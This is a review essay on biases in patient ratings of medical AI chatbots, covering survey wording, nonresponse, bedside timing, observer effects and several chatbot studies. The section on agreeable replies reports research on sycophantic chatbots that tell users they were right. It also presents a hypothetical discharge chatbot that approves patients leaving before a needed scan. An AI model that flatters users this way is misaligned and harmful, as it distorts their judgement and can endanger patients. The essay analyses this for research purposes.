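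*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) points out that most earlier experiments assigned people to a human or an AI and did not let them choose. As the title indicates, people who could choose tended to pick the human, even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. A high empathy score is therefore poor evidence of acceptability, in the sense of willingness to talk to an AI.

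### Longer replies and agreeable ones

Some features of a reply, possibly including its length, can earn it a better rating without making the advice more accurate. Yong (2024), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, had ChatGPT answer complaint emails that a large hospital's patient relations department had also answered. The 188 raters, 115 of them health care workers, scored both sets of replies out of 10. ChatGPT's median score was 8 on every measure, while the hospital's was 4 for empathy and 5 for the rest.

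ChatGPT's replies were also three times as long as those from hospital staff, averaging 238 words compared with 76. Each extra word went with a score 0.015 to 0.019 points higher. At that rate, the 162 extra words would predict a gain of 2.4 to 3.1 points, close to the whole difference for most measures. This calculation overstates the effect of length, because when Yong analysed ChatGPT's and the staff's replies separately, longer replies scored higher only if staff had written them, and ChatGPT's scored high at any length.

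Staff who wrote more may have answered more of the complaint, so raters may have been rewarding completeness rather than length. Even ChatGPT's shorter replies may have covered every point. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to pad one reply with sentences that add nothing and randomize who reads which version. ChatGPT also worked from the complaint alone, whereas the staff had to account for what had happened. Raters who had no part in the dispute could not tell whether a generous apology was accurate or a promised improvement would take place.

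The evidence on agreement is stronger because researchers have varied it deliberately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too much, in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two experiments, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute, such as a quarrel with relatives, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The study's 2025 preprint gives the chatbot's hidden instructions. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

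People rated replies from the version that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments, trusted that version more and were more inclined to use it again. In the live conversations, the quality rating rose by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The same people became more convinced that they had been right (by 1.03 points) and less willing to apologize or make amends (by 0.49 points). Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair.

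In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues also told half the participants that a human had written the reply. This raised the quality rating by about 0.64 points, compared with 0.90 for agreement. People who believed an AI had written the reply rated it lower and trusted it less, but it influenced them just as strongly, so a low rating doesn't mean that a patient will ignore the advice.

The comparison exaggerates how much a chatbot's ratings would fall if it were honest. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one that told users they had behaved badly, and had no neutral version. A tactful chatbot that sometimes disagreed might lose much less than half a point. The disputes were also not medical, and patients may expect a health tool to contradict them.

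### Choosing a chatbot by its ratings

Flattery becomes dangerous when developers use ratings to train a chatbot. They commonly show people two replies, record which one they prefer and train the model to write more replies like it. If people prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. Cheng and colleagues suspect this has already happened. The 11 models they tested, which are now more than a year old, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

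A hospital can produce the same result without training anything, by picking the version that patients rate highest. Suppose it tries two versions of a discharge chatbot on 100 patients each. In each group, 90 patients are happy with the advice and rate it 4.5 on average. The other ten want to go home but need to stay for a scan. The first version tells them to stay, and they give it 3.5. The second says that leaving sounds reasonable, and they give it 4.5. The averages are 4.4 and 4.5, so the hospital chooses the version that sends ten patients home without a scan.

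The difference in ratings is tiny because the harm falls on a few people, and those people are pleased. Mrs Marsh could easily be one of the ten, because she wants to get back to her husband before nightfall.

The hospital could still use patients' ratings to choose among the versions that pass a safety review, which would include tests with simulated patients who insist on something unwise. Flattery could still raise a version's ratings, but a version that failed the review would not be chosen, however highly patients rated it.

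### Turning the question round

Ratings also depend on how researchers phrase the question. One reason is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, which is that people automatically accept a statement as they take it in and only then reconsider it. Reconsidering takes effort, so someone who is tired or uninterested may skip it.

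Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, tested whether the wording of survey statements changes ratings among 2,222 patients of primary care clinics in six Nigerian states. Interviewers read each patient up to 11 statements about the visit. Some patients heard only positive statements, others heard only negative ones, and a smaller group heard a mixture. Patients were assigned to these groups at random, so the groups should have had equally good care. The World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them* gives the two versions for laboratory charges as "The lab fees were reasonable today" and "The lab fees were too expensive". Patients could agree, disagree or do neither, and agreeing with a positive statement or disagreeing with a negative one counted as a favourable answer.

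The table uses the detailed results in Dunsch (2022), *Randomized Controlled Trials in West Africa*, a thesis that includes the study.

| Subject of the statement | Favourable, positive wording | Favourable, negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| Explanation | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Trust | 98.8% | 88.6% |
| Privacy | 88.8% | 77.7% |
| Laboratory fees | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| All 11 statements | 94.9% | 87.4% |

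Ratings of respect and explanation changed least, which is mildly reassuring for studies of chatbots. But changing the wording alone raised the share of patients who did not give a favourable answer about respect from 1.4% to 3.9%, so a clinic looking for dissatisfied patients would find almost three times as many.

It is tempting to read the lower figures as the truth, but negative wording has its own bias. Suppose a share *a* of patients agree with everything, and a share *s* of the others are satisfied and answer honestly:

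favourable answers to positive wording = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

favourable answers to negative wording = (1 − *a*) × *s*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *a*, which is 7.5% for all the statements together. Then *s* is 0.874 / 0.925, or about 94.5%. If the patients who agree with everything are as satisfied as the rest, the true figure is also 94.5%, so the positive wording is almost right and the negative wording is seven points too low. If none of those patients are satisfied, the true figure is 87.4%. Dunsch and colleagues conclude that standard surveys probably overstate the quality of care, but on this simple model the overstatement could be from nothing to 7.5 points.

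The model is also too simple, because a fixed group who agreed with everything would lower every item by the same amount, but the drop was 2.5 points for respect and 18.9 for laboratory fees. The figure for fees is imprecise because only 178 patients answered that question, but trust and privacy also fell by 10 points or more. People may agree more readily when they have no firm opinion. Some pairs of statements also aren't exact opposites, since a fee can be reasonable for the service and still too expensive for the patient.

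Researchers often mix positive and negative statements to solve the problem. In the mixed group, positive statements got almost the same answers as before, but ratings from negative statements were 12.4 points below those from the positive wording, compared with 6.7 points below in the all-negative survey. Some patients may have missed the change of direction and kept agreeing. Mixing therefore moves the average towards the middle without making any single answer more accurate, so it does little for a study that reports respect and clarity separately.

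Dunsch also recommends avoiding the agree-or-disagree format. A question such as "How clearly did the tablet explain when to come back?", with answers from "not at all" to "completely", gives patients no statement to agree with. The ED GOAL-AI survey used answers of this kind, including "completely respectful", so acquiescence is less of a concern for its results than for those from a scale of only favourable statements. Within one trial, both arms at least answer the same questions. Comparing scores from two hospitals that worded their questions differently is riskier, because wording alone moved the Nigerian average by more than seven points.

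The way survey results are presented can similarly affect their readers. *Citizen (Dis)satisfaction* found that Danish citizens thought worse of hospital services after seeing the share of dissatisfied patients than after seeing the equivalent share of satisfied ones. "Three of 55 patients withheld the top rating for respect" may therefore leave a different impression from "95% called it completely respectful".

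### Fictional cases as a yardstick

Improving a question's wording cannot ensure that two patients mean the same thing by "very good". *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the problem with an observation by the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala had the highest literacy and longest lives of any Indian state, yet its people reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, who had poor medical services and short lives, reported very little. Residents of the two states were evidently judging their health by different standards.

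Anchoring vignettes measure each person's standard directly. After people rate themselves, they use the same scale to rate several fictional people in short written cases. Bauhoff's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* includes a case from a mobility survey about an athlete who runs 20 kilometres twice a week. Everyone reads the same cases, so any difference in how two people rate a case comes from how they use the scale. Researchers then record where a person's own rating falls among that person's ratings of the cases.

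The method could work for a chatbot. Suppose a hospital asks "How respectfully did the tablet treat you?", with answers from 1 to 5, and adds three cases:

- Case A: the tablet lets Anna finish each answer, and tells her she can skip any question.
- Case B: the tablet is polite to Brian but moves on before he has finished.
- Case C: the tablet cuts Carol off and asks again about something she has already explained.

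Mrs Marsh and Leonard Bell, another invented patient, both give their own conversation a 5.

| Rated conversation | Mrs Marsh | Mr Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 5 | 5 |
| Case A | 4 | 5 |
| Case B | 3 | 5 |
| Case C | 1 | 3 |

These two patients count the same in a top-box score. The cases show that Mrs Marsh is a strict judge who found her own conversation better than Anna's. Mr Bell gives a 5 even to a tablet that interrupts, so his own 5 shows only that he was treated better than Carol. He may have had a better conversation than Mrs Marsh, or the tablet may have hurried him as it hurried Brian.

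Mr Bell's answers also show that the method cannot separate experiences to which a person gives the same number, so it may not remove a ceiling effect. Adding an even more considerate case would not help, because he would also give it a 5, but a scale with more points at the top might. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, a later paper on the method, offers ways to test which cases are worth including.

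The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people judge themselves and the fictional cases by the same standard. This could easily fail in a hospital. If Mr Bell is grateful to the staff, he may be generous about his own tablet and strict about Brian's. His own conversation would then rank too high, and the correction would not remove the effect of his politeness. Vignettes therefore correct better for people who rate everything generously than for people who are generous only to their own hospital.

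The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each case in the same way, apart from random error. One patient may find Case B rude, while another finds the quick tablet considerate in a busy department. They would then disagree about what respect is as well as how much of it earns a 5, and the cases would no longer provide a common standard for comparing their ratings. Interviews in which patients explain their ratings of the cases can reveal such disagreements before the main study.

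The cases are also a lot of reading for someone with a head injury, since King, Murray and colleagues usually use five to seven for each question, in random order. With their statistical model, only some respondents need to rate the cases. A hospital could ask a sample of patients who feel well enough, but it would have to assume that sicker patients use the scale in much the same way.

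## Biases in surveys of emergency and hospital patients

Sicker patients are often missing from surveys, and the circumstances in which patients answer can raise or lower their ratings. Most of the evidence on these biases comes from surveys about doctors, nurses and hospitals, but it still helps in judging studies of AI because those studies recruit similar patients in similar places and ask similar questions.

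### Whom researchers approach

Researchers have to leave out anyone who cannot consent, which excludes many of the most seriously ill and confused patients. They often leave out people who don't speak the study's language, and they miss everyone who comes in when no researcher is on duty.

Surveys in emergency departments can miss most patients. In *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores* (Willner, 2025), medical students surveyed patients about to go home from a Pennsylvania emergency department. They did not approach patients in the most urgent triage category or those with a mental health or substance use diagnosis, and they typically worked eight to ten hours a day, on weekdays only. Over 12 weeks they approached 625 people, about 7% of the 8,460 patients discharged during the study. For *Effect of Real-Time Surveys on Patient Satisfaction Scores in the Emergency Department*,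 Sobel, Bates and colleagues (2019) surveyed only English speakers in Tucson, Arizona, and acknowledge that this excluded a significant share of the department's patients.

A response rate usually doesn't reveal such exclusions. In *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*, a randomized trial of ways to survey people after a hospital stay, 1,666 of the 36,001 sampled patients (4.6%) counted as ineligible because they had died or a physical, mental or language barrier kept them from completing the survey. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing survey methods, but a hospital that plans to offer a chatbot to everyone needs to know how many of its patients could not have used it.

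Exclusions almost certainly inflate ratings of clarity, because a patient who can't follow English will not find an English-speaking tablet clear. Suppose a study excludes 30% of a department's patients, and 90% of those it includes call the tablet clear. If only 50% of the excluded patients would say the same, the figure for the whole department would be 78% (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50).

The effect on respectfulness ratings is harder to predict. Hoonpongsimanont, Sahota and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency department patient experience*, surveyed English-speaking patients at a Californian emergency department. White patients' odds of giving the top rating for overall care were 2.4 times those of other patients, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the doctor's courtesy. A mostly White sample could therefore inflate the overall care score and leave the courtesy score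 almost unchanged.

The easiest step is to list everyone who came in during the study and record why researchers did not approach some of them. This takes a minute or so per patient and doesn't remove the bias, but it lets readers see how large the excluded group was. Recruiting at random times also takes little effort. In their survey of Syrian mental health patients, McGrath and colleagues randomly assigned each practitioner a weekday and either mornings or afternoons each month, and recruited from the patients who came at those times. A study in an emergency department would have to include nights and weekends, when researchers are harder to find.

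Translation and interpreters cost more, and researchers must check both the translated AI and the translated questionnaire. When patients are confused, researchers can involve a relative. *Enhancing emergency department experiences for older adults* (Kwon, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies, including a pilot of the nurse-led ED GOAL conversation with 26 pairs of cognitively impaired patients and their caregivers. Most participants felt heard, understood and respected, and 77% completed the follow-up. Even people with moderate dementia can therefore take part in such a study, though a pair's high rating may reflect the caregiver's opinion more than the patient's. Kwon and colleagues also judged the sample unrepresentative.

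### Who answers

Repplinger, Ravi and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of an Emergency Department Front-End Redesign on Patient-Reported Satisfaction*, give an unusually full account of how many patients one survey lost. It covers a year at a hospital in Wisconsin:

| Stage | Patients | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Came to the emergency department | 50,358 | 100% |
| Went home from it | 34,083 | 68% |
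| Got a survey a week later | 14,075 | 28% |
| Returned the survey | 2,358 | 5% |

The drop from 34,083 to 14,075 probably introduced little bias, because the hospital sent the survey to every third adult and every second child, regardless of how their visit had gone. The drop from 14,075 to 2,358 is more worrying, because the 11,717 people who did not return the survey may have had different opinions from those who did.

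Swiss data suggest that patients who don't respond to satisfaction surveys are probably less satisfied than those who do. Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure (2020), in *Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland*, analysed surveys sent to 350,972 people after an inpatient stay, of whom 47% responded. Hospitals with higher average satisfaction also had higher response rates (a correlation of 0.61). The researchers looked for the relationship between satisfaction and responding that best reproduced these response rates, and estimated that about 70% of completely satisfied patients responded, compared with around 20% of those who would have scored their care between 3 and 7 out of 10. The least satisfied patients were slightly more likely to respond than this middle group, presumably because some wanted to complain.

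The effect on a top-box score can be large. Among the Swiss patients who responded, 72% gave 10 out of 10 for being treated with respect and dignity. Their share of everyone who got the survey follows from the response rates:

share of all patients = share of respondents × overall response rate / response rate of this group

If patients who gave 10 for respect were as likely to respond as the completely satisfied, the result is 72% × 47 / 70, or about 48%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the 70% response rate applies to people who gave full marks on all five survey questions, and some who gave 10 for respect were less happy with other things.

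The estimate rests on the strong assumption that satisfaction affects response in the same way at every hospital. The five large university hospitals showed no correlation between satisfaction and response. Agreeable people may also be more inclined both to give high ratings and to return surveys, in which case they would not be responding because of good care. Either way, the average rating is too high. Perneger and colleagues found that the bias was largest at the hospitals with the lowest scores but barely changed the hospitals' ranking. A similar bias in a comparison of two chatbots would probably leave the better one ahead but understate the gap between them.

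Bedside surveys also miss some dissatisfied patients, even though more people agree to take part. Half of the patients whom Willner's students approached agreed. Several of the others said they declined because they were dissatisfied with their care, a reason that is lost if researchers record only the refusal.

Statistical weighting can correct part of the bias. *Mode Effects Between Mobile Web and Telephone Surveys on Patient Experience Scores*, an analysis of a Korean trial with 3,200 patients, uses inverse probability weighting, which counts each answer in proportion to the number of similar people it has to represent:

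weight = 1 / probability of responding

Suppose a hospital surveys 100 older and 100 younger patients about a chatbot. Sixty older patients respond, with an average rating of 4.6, and 20 younger patients respond, with an average of 4.2. The unweighted average is 4.5. Weighting each response by the inverse of its group's response rate (1/0.6 and 1/0.2) makes the two age groups count equally and lowers the average to 4.4. This takes almost no extra work if the hospital already has the patients' ages. But it assumes that, within each age group, people who didn't respond would have answered like those who did, and the Swiss results make that doubtful.

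Following up with patients who have not responded is slower but requires fewer assumptions. Earlier research cited by Perneger and colleagues found that patients who respond only after a reminder report lower satisfaction, so stopping after one mailing tends to miss less satisfied patients. In American emergency departments, mail followed by phone calls has produced the highest response rates. Parast, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Push-To-Web Mixed Mode Approaches on Survey Response Rates*, randomized patients to different combinations of web, text message, mail and phone. Mail with phone follow-up, which requires paid interviewers, had a 25.5% response rate, compared with 18.6% across the whole experiment. About three in four patients still did not respond.

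### At the bedside or later

Patients tend to give higher ratings before they leave than in surveys days or weeks later. Three American teams compared the two sets of ratings in the same emergency department. Press Ganey, a company that surveys patients for hospitals, ran the later survey in the first two studies in the table. Scores in those two studies are out of 100.

| Study | Question | Before leaving | Later |
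|---|---|---|---|
| Willner | Felt informed | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Willner | Doctor took time to listen | 85.0 | 79.6 |
| Willner | Satisfaction with the care team | 83.0 | 74.7 |
| Hoonpongsimanont and colleagues | Doctor kept the patient informed | 95.1 | 83.5 |
| Hoonpongsimanont and colleagues | Doctor's courtesy | 98.1 | 87.9 |
| Sobel and colleagues | Would recommend the department | 93–98% | 62–74% |

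The ranges in the last row cover the six months in which Sobel and colleagues collected enough bedside surveys to compare.

The 8.3-point gap in satisfaction with the care team is equivalent to a third of patients moving up one answer, since the five possible answers are 25 points apart on the 100-point scale. Willner notes that even five points could move a hospital 30 places on a scale of 100 in the national rankings.

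None of these teams randomly assigned patients to a survey time or method, and the samples differed. In California, the later survey went only to patients who had stayed at least one night. In Tucson, the later survey covered only admitted patients and used different answer options. In Pennsylvania, the refusals alone could explain the gap. If the half who declined the bedside survey would have given the care team an average of 66, the average for everyone approached would have been about 75, the same as in the mailed survey.

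Randomized experiments provide better evidence, although they mostly compare ways of contacting patients after they have gone home. The review *Approaches for enhancing patient-reported experience measurement with ethnically diverse communities* lists the largest of them for emergency care. Researchers drew a random sample of 16,006 patients from 50 American hospitals and surveyed them in English by mail (14% responded), by phone (22%), or by mail with phone follow-up (29%). Patients in the two groups with phone calls tended to answer more positively than those in the mail-only group.

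Talking to an interviewer may have led patients to give higher ratings. Random assignment can't prove this, because researchers could assign how they contacted people but not who responded. Some of the difference in scores could come from patients who would answer a call but ignore a letter. If those patients were less satisfied, as the Swiss findings suggest, the interviewer's effect was larger than that difference.

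On-site surveys can get more responses than mailed ones, but only if the hospital can run them properly. Yarris, Fu and colleagues (*Comparison of Mailed vs. On-site Emergency Department Patient Satisfaction Surveys*, 2014) randomly assigned patients to fill in a survey before leaving or to get the same one by mail a week later. The completion rate was 53% on site and 24% by mail. In another randomized test, by Mathews, Parast and colleagues (*Methods for Improving Response Rates in an Emergency Department Setting*, 2019), on-site paper surveys and web-only surveys had response rates between 0.8% and 9.6%, compared with 25.3% for mail with phone follow-up. Handing out surveys on site proved difficult, and staff could choose who got one.

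Getting a high response rate at the bedside also costs money. Willner's students spent 480 hours collecting 313 surveys, or about an hour and a half per survey. At $10 an hour, that is $4,800, or close to $20,000 for a full year.

The mistake a hospital is most likely to make is comparing a chatbot's bedside ratings with the ratings its doctors get by mail. In California, the same group of doctors scored 97.8 for listening at the bedside and 86.1 in the later mailed survey. A chatbot that scored 95 at the bedside would seem better than the doctors if compared with their mailed score, even though they scored higher at the bedside. Hospitals can avoid this by surveying patients about both at the same time and by the same method, which usually means collecting new ratings of the doctors.

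### Who is watching

Patients may fear the consequences of complaining. Berry, Danaher and colleagues (2017), in *When Patients and Their Families Feel Like Hostages to Health Care*, argue that seriously ill people sometimes behave as if negotiating for their own safety. They play down their concerns, ask for less than they need or keep quiet, because they don't want to annoy the people they depend on.

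One of the article's authors, a doctor, describes doing this herself after major surgery. She heard a nurse call her "difficult" for refusing a blood sample until her pain was better controlled. She then made small talk, complimented the staff and sympathized about their workload, because she believed they would give her their best care only if they liked her. A survey that afternoon might well have recorded her as satisfied.

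Berry and colleagues think the same fear can distort surveys even when researchers promise anonymity, but they don't estimate how often this happens or how much it raises ratings. Their argument implies that the effect should be strongest in people who are very ill and still need care, such as a patient who rates a tablet while waiting for a scan, and weaker in patients who are about to leave.

The clearest warning sign of bias is a survey with almost no criticism. Alasousi, Al-Harran and colleagues (2026), in *Patient satisfaction with the implementation of the family medicine model*, surveyed 253 patients at a health centre in Kuwait. Doctors gave their patients the link to the anonymous questionnaire right after the consultation. On each of the seven questions, between 74% and 81% of patients chose the top answer and no more than 2% were dissatisfied. Alasousi and colleagues suspect that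 patients felt pressure to be positive. The care may also have been very good, since each patient had a 20-minute appointment, and the study had no comparison group to test either explanation.

Independent staff and privacy should reduce the pressure on patients, but scores can still be high. In California, research associates who had no part in patients' care gave them the tablet, and patients answered anonymously in a private area after treatment. Even so, the average courtesy score was 98.1. Sobel and colleagues, whose student volunteers collected the bedside surveys, suggest that their patients may have doubted that their answers were anonymous.

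Doctors also behave differently when they know about a survey. In Tucson, resident doctors (those still in specialist training) sat down with 36% of patients before the researchers announced the study and with 50% afterwards. The share who wrote their names on the patient's whiteboard rose from 43% to 59%. Patients' ratings didn't rise, perhaps because about 97% had already called their care good or great. Staff in an AI study may similarly explain the tablet more patiently than usual if they know that researchers are watching.

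Willner points out that his comparison cannot separate the effect of asking early from the effect of having a person there. A hospital could separate them by randomizing patients to four groups: a bedside survey with a staff member present, a bedside survey alone, a phone interview a week later, or a web link a week later. If the standard deviation of scores were about 22 points, as in the later Californian survey, 600 completed surveys would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of either timing or a person's presence. The 150 bedside surveys with staff present would take about 225 hours, at an hour and a half each.

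A simpler precaution is for the researcher to leave the room and for patients to seal their answers in an envelope or send them straight to an outside organization. Patients who can't see the screen or hold a pen would then need help from someone who isn't treating them, or they would drop out of the survey.

### What patients mean by a high score

Patients can rate a bad experience highly even when they aren't afraid of anyone. Williams, Coyle and Healy (1998), in *The meaning of patient satisfaction*, interviewed 29 people who used mental health services and found that many of their "satisfied" answers on a standard questionnaire hid negative experiences. Patients tended to excuse poor care if they thought the service couldn't have avoided it.

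Mrs Marsh disliked being overheard, but she could see that the department was full and the nurses had nowhere else to put her, so she could easily blame no one and give full marks for respect. Her answer would be honest, but a hospital that read only the score would not learn that it needs a quieter corner for the tablet.

McGrath and colleagues found that Syrian patients made the same kind of allowance for their counsellors. Many of the least satisfied said they would return because the counsellor had listened and treated them with respect, even though their problems remained. They saw poverty, displacement and the recent earthquake as problems no counsellor could fix. One man with obsessive-compulsive disorder had received only advice and breathing exercises, but said the counsellor had given him everything he could.

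Low expectations push ratings up, and they could matter more for AI. A patient who thinks of the tablet as a simple machine may not mind if it repeats a question, but someone who uses a good chatbot every day might. As people get used to better systems, a hospital's ratings could fall even if its software stays the same.

Questions about specific events make it harder for patients to excuse problems with their care. Many hospital patients who say they are satisfied also report particular problems when asked about them. Besides asking how respectful the tablet was, a researcher could ask whether it interrupted, whether other people could hear, and whether the patient wanted to skip a question but felt unable to. These extra questions take time to answer, which is a burden for someone with a headache.

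Lloyd, Jenkinson and colleagues (2014), in *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment*, describe another option, a scale on which patients first rank six features of a service and then rate them. It distinguished between patients better than a general satisfaction question and produced lower scores. A patient who won't call anything bad may still rank privacy last. The ratings are still necessary because the ranking alone doesn't show whether privacy was poor or only slightly less good than the rest.

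### Pain, waiting and memory

Patients' ratings can be affected by things unrelated to the person or software they are rating. Patterson and colleagues compared satisfaction scores for the same doctors at two emergency departments, one at a large teaching hospital and one at a small community site. The doctors scored lower at the busier department, where patients waited longer.

Repplinger and colleagues found an effect of the surroundings that length of stay alone didn't explain. Their hospital treated some patients entirely in a sectioned-off part of the waiting room. These patients spent about an hour less in the department on average, but only 53% rated their overall care "very good", compared with 63% of other patients. They often had to go back to the waiting room between tests and had no private television or call button. Their ratings of the doctors and nurses didn't differ significantly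 from those of other patients. Questions about a particular person may therefore be less sensitive to the surroundings than overall ratings, although Patterson's comparison suggests that the surroundings affect them too.

Pain probably lowers ratings too. In Repplinger and colleagues' data, patients who received opioid painkillers had 0.73 times the odds of other patients of calling their care "very good". If 64% of patients without opioids gave that rating, about 56% of those with opioids would. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for age, length of stay and other factors, and receiving an opioid is only a rough sign of pain. Relief could raise ratings. A patient who has just been told that her scan is clear may rate everything about her visit more favourably, including the conversational AI.

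In a trial that randomizes patients within the same department, pain and waiting times mostly add noise to the ratings, because they are similar in both groups. They can seriously mislead a hospital that compares ratings before and after it introduces an AI, especially if one period falls in the winter rush. Researchers can compare patients in similar circumstances if they record each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and the length of the wait, which takes less than a minute. The main drawback is that the study must be larger, because each subgroup has to be big enough to compare.

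Waiting until patients feel better creates a different problem, because they forget. O'Cathain, Knowles and Nicholl (2010), in *Testing survey methodology to measure patients' experiences and views*, surveyed the British public by mail and by phone about their use of emergency and urgent care in the previous three months. In both surveys, people's recall of such events fell by half after four weeks. People presumably remember a frightening night in hospital more easily than a phone call to a doctor, but few would remember the wording of a question on a tablet for a month.

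Later experiences also change how people judge the visit. Sobel and colleagues mention that patients may have received the hospital's bill before they answered the later survey. Mrs Marsh might find out within days that nobody had asked about her blood thinner. She would then probably give the tablet a lower rating, which would reflect less accurately how respectful the conversation felt but more accurately whether it had served her well.

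Fading memory can therefore bias ratings up or down. It is best to ask about courtesy and clarity on the same day, when patients can still recall details, and about usefulness a week or two later, when they know what happened next. Many patients will not answer the second survey, so researchers should check whether those who do gave higher ratings in the first.

### How much of this applies to AI

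Researchers have partly measured some of these biases for AI. AMIE's participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients, fewer patients gave ratings when the service offered Mo, and staff help with PreA made no significant difference to how patients rated their doctors.

The rest is mostly inferred from studies of human care. The pilots of ED GOAL-AI and AMIE and the trials of PreA and Mo did not compare bedside ratings of a conversation with later ratings of it, or vary whether anyone was present while patients filled in the survey. The J-shaped link between satisfaction and survey response was found among patients after Swiss hospital stays, and the evidence on dependence concerns patients' relationships with doctors and nurses.

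The inference could be wrong, because people may criticize software more freely than they criticize a nurse. A tablet has no feelings to hurt and will not be looking after them tonight. If so, bedside surveys flatter nurses more than they flatter AI, and a fair comparison could reverse the result. Here are invented average ratings for respect:

| How patients answer | Nurse | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
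| At the bedside, with a researcher present | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| At home, alone | 4.2 | 4.4 |

In this example, the nurse scores higher than the tablet in the bedside survey but lower in the home survey, although neither treated anyone differently. A bedside pilot would have understated how well the tablet compares with the nurse, even though both bedside scores were too high.

Alternatively, patients may see the tablet as belonging to the person who brought it. Giving it a low rating would then feel like criticizing a friendly researcher, and if patients answered at home instead, its rating would fall as much as the nurse's. An experiment with these four groups could distinguish between the two explanations.

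A study with several researchers can check for the second effect at no extra cost. They all use the same software, so its ratings shouldn't depend much on which researcher recruited the patient. If one researcher's patients give an average rating of 4.8 and another's give 4.3, patients are probably rating the researchers as well, unless the two work at different times or choose different patients. For comparison, McGrath and colleagues found that about 13% of the variation in satisfaction with mental health care was between the practitioners who provided it. A similar figure for researchers who only handed over a tablet would be a serious concern.

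### A bedside pilot

In the ED GOAL-AI pilot, most of these biases probably raised the ratings, because the patients were English-speaking volunteers who answered while still in the hospital's care, soon after talking with a researcher at the bedside. Pain, long waits and a dislike of talking to machines may have lowered some ratings. There is no reliable estimate of the size of any of these effects for this kind of patient and tool, so any fixed correction to the 95% who called the agent "completely respectful" would be guesswork.

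A future pilot could measure at least one of these biases by randomly choosing half of its patients to answer in private. With 55 patients, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if a rating of 95% with the researcher present fell to about 65% in private. A fall that large may be plausible, because the two Californian surveys differed by almost as much, with 93% of patients rating the doctor's courtesy "very good" before they left and 65% in the later survey. To detect a fall from 95% to 85%, the pilot would need about 140 patients in each half.

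## Evidence of respect from transcripts, interviews and behaviour

A low score for respect doesn't show what the patient thought was wrong, and patients who rate a chatbot highly may be making allowances for it. Researchers can often learn more by interviewing patients, reading the conversation or recording what patients did, such as hanging up, although these methods have their own biases.

### Asa, a chatbot receptionist

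A GP surgery in Islington, north London, tried Asa, a generative AI receptionist that messages patients on WhatsApp, invites them to cervical screening and books their appointments. For *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot*, Dippold, Ghosh and Mold (2026) interviewed seven patients there and surveyed 300 people eligible for screening. They sorted the answers under the six headings of GAAFFE, a framework for analysing relationships: goals, autonomy, attention, face (roughly, a person's dignity), fairness and ethicality.

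The University of Surrey's *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026) describes sharply divided reactions to the chatbot Asa. Patients who liked it called it "friendly", "kind" and "not forceful". Several found it easier to say they had to cancel because of their period to a chatbot with a female persona than to a male receptionist. But many found follow-up messages within 24 hours intrusive and "Let's book you in" aggressive. An average score for respect would have hidden this split and would not have identified which sentence the developer should change.

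The most consistent complaints were about ethics, including data security and the blurred line between human and machine. Asa's first invitation told patients that it wasn't human but that they could chat to it as they would with a real person. This was presumably meant to put them at ease, but many found it suspicious. From February 2025, the invitation no longer mentioned a real person and instead offered to answer questions about screening. It kept "Let's get you booked in", which is almost the phrase patients called aggressive. *Improving chatbot design and intent recognition* (Dippold, Mold and Ghosh, 2025) reproduces both versions.

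The University of Surrey's *Can adaptive language save lives?* reports that engagement rose by 25% in a second group of patients after the researchers advised cutting unnecessary text and making the messages clearer. The page mentions no control group, and the second group may have differed in other ways. A 25% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 50% or from 4% to 5%.

The survey asked 300 people how they felt about an appointment invitation. *Cervical Screening chatbot* (Dippold, Ghosh and Mold, 2025), the record of the study's data, describes them as eligible for screening, not as users of Asa, so many were probably judging a sample message. Someone who has just received a second reminder during a working day may feel more strongly about it. The seven interviewees came from the surgery, but a sample of seven can easily miss a common complaint. If one patient in five objects to something,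 there is a 21% chance (0.8^7) that none of seven randomly chosen patients will object to it.

### Clinicians posing as a chatbot

*Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, with two medically trained people. In summer 2023, 33 patients at a walk-in clinic in the Toronto area typed answers to what they all believed was an automated chatbot. GPT-4 wrote the replies to 16 of them, and one of the two people wrote the replies to each of the other 17. GPT-4 and the humans followed the same script of 15 questions, with instructions to follow up vague answers. A person copied GPT-4's replies into the chat by hand, so patients waited about equally long in both groups.

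Most patients in both groups were willing to use the chatbot again, and their ratings of its quality did not differ significantly. With so few patients, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is very large. The transcripts differed more clearly:

| Average per conversation | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Appreciation ("Thank you for your honesty") | 8.3 | 6.6 |
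| Acknowledgement ("I see") | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Compassion ("I am sorry") | 1.4 | 2.7 |

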